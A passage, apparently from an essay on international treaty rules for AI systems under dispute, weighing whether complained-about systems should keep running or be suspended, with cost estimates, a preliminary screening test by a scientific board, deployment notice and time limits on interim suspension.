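If the daily risk is steady, the length of the dispute doesn't change this comparison, because lost income and expected deaths grow together. But the choice of rule affects who wants to stall. The home state does if the copies may run until a decision, and a complaining state with a competing product does if they must stay off.

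Coverage from the moment of any complaint would therefore go too far. Suppose only one complaint in 10,000 concerned a system that would kill a million people. Stopping all 10,000 systems for 120 days would cost $24 trillion and prevent a loss of $10 trillion. If a quick preliminary test by the scientific board discarded nine-tenths of the complaints without missing the dangerous system, the cost would fall to $2.4 trillion. The better rule would therefore cover the copies only once they had failed such a test. A short pause for the test would cost the company $20 million a day.

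Systems already in use need different treatment, because switching off one that hospitals rely on could kill people. But if the treaty simply exempted them, companies would rush to deploy before anyone complained. If companies had to give notice before deployment, most of the delay would happen before anyone depended on the product. Interim coverage should also end after a fixed period, so that a rival can't prolong it, but that period shouldn't include any time when the company or its home state withholds access for testing.
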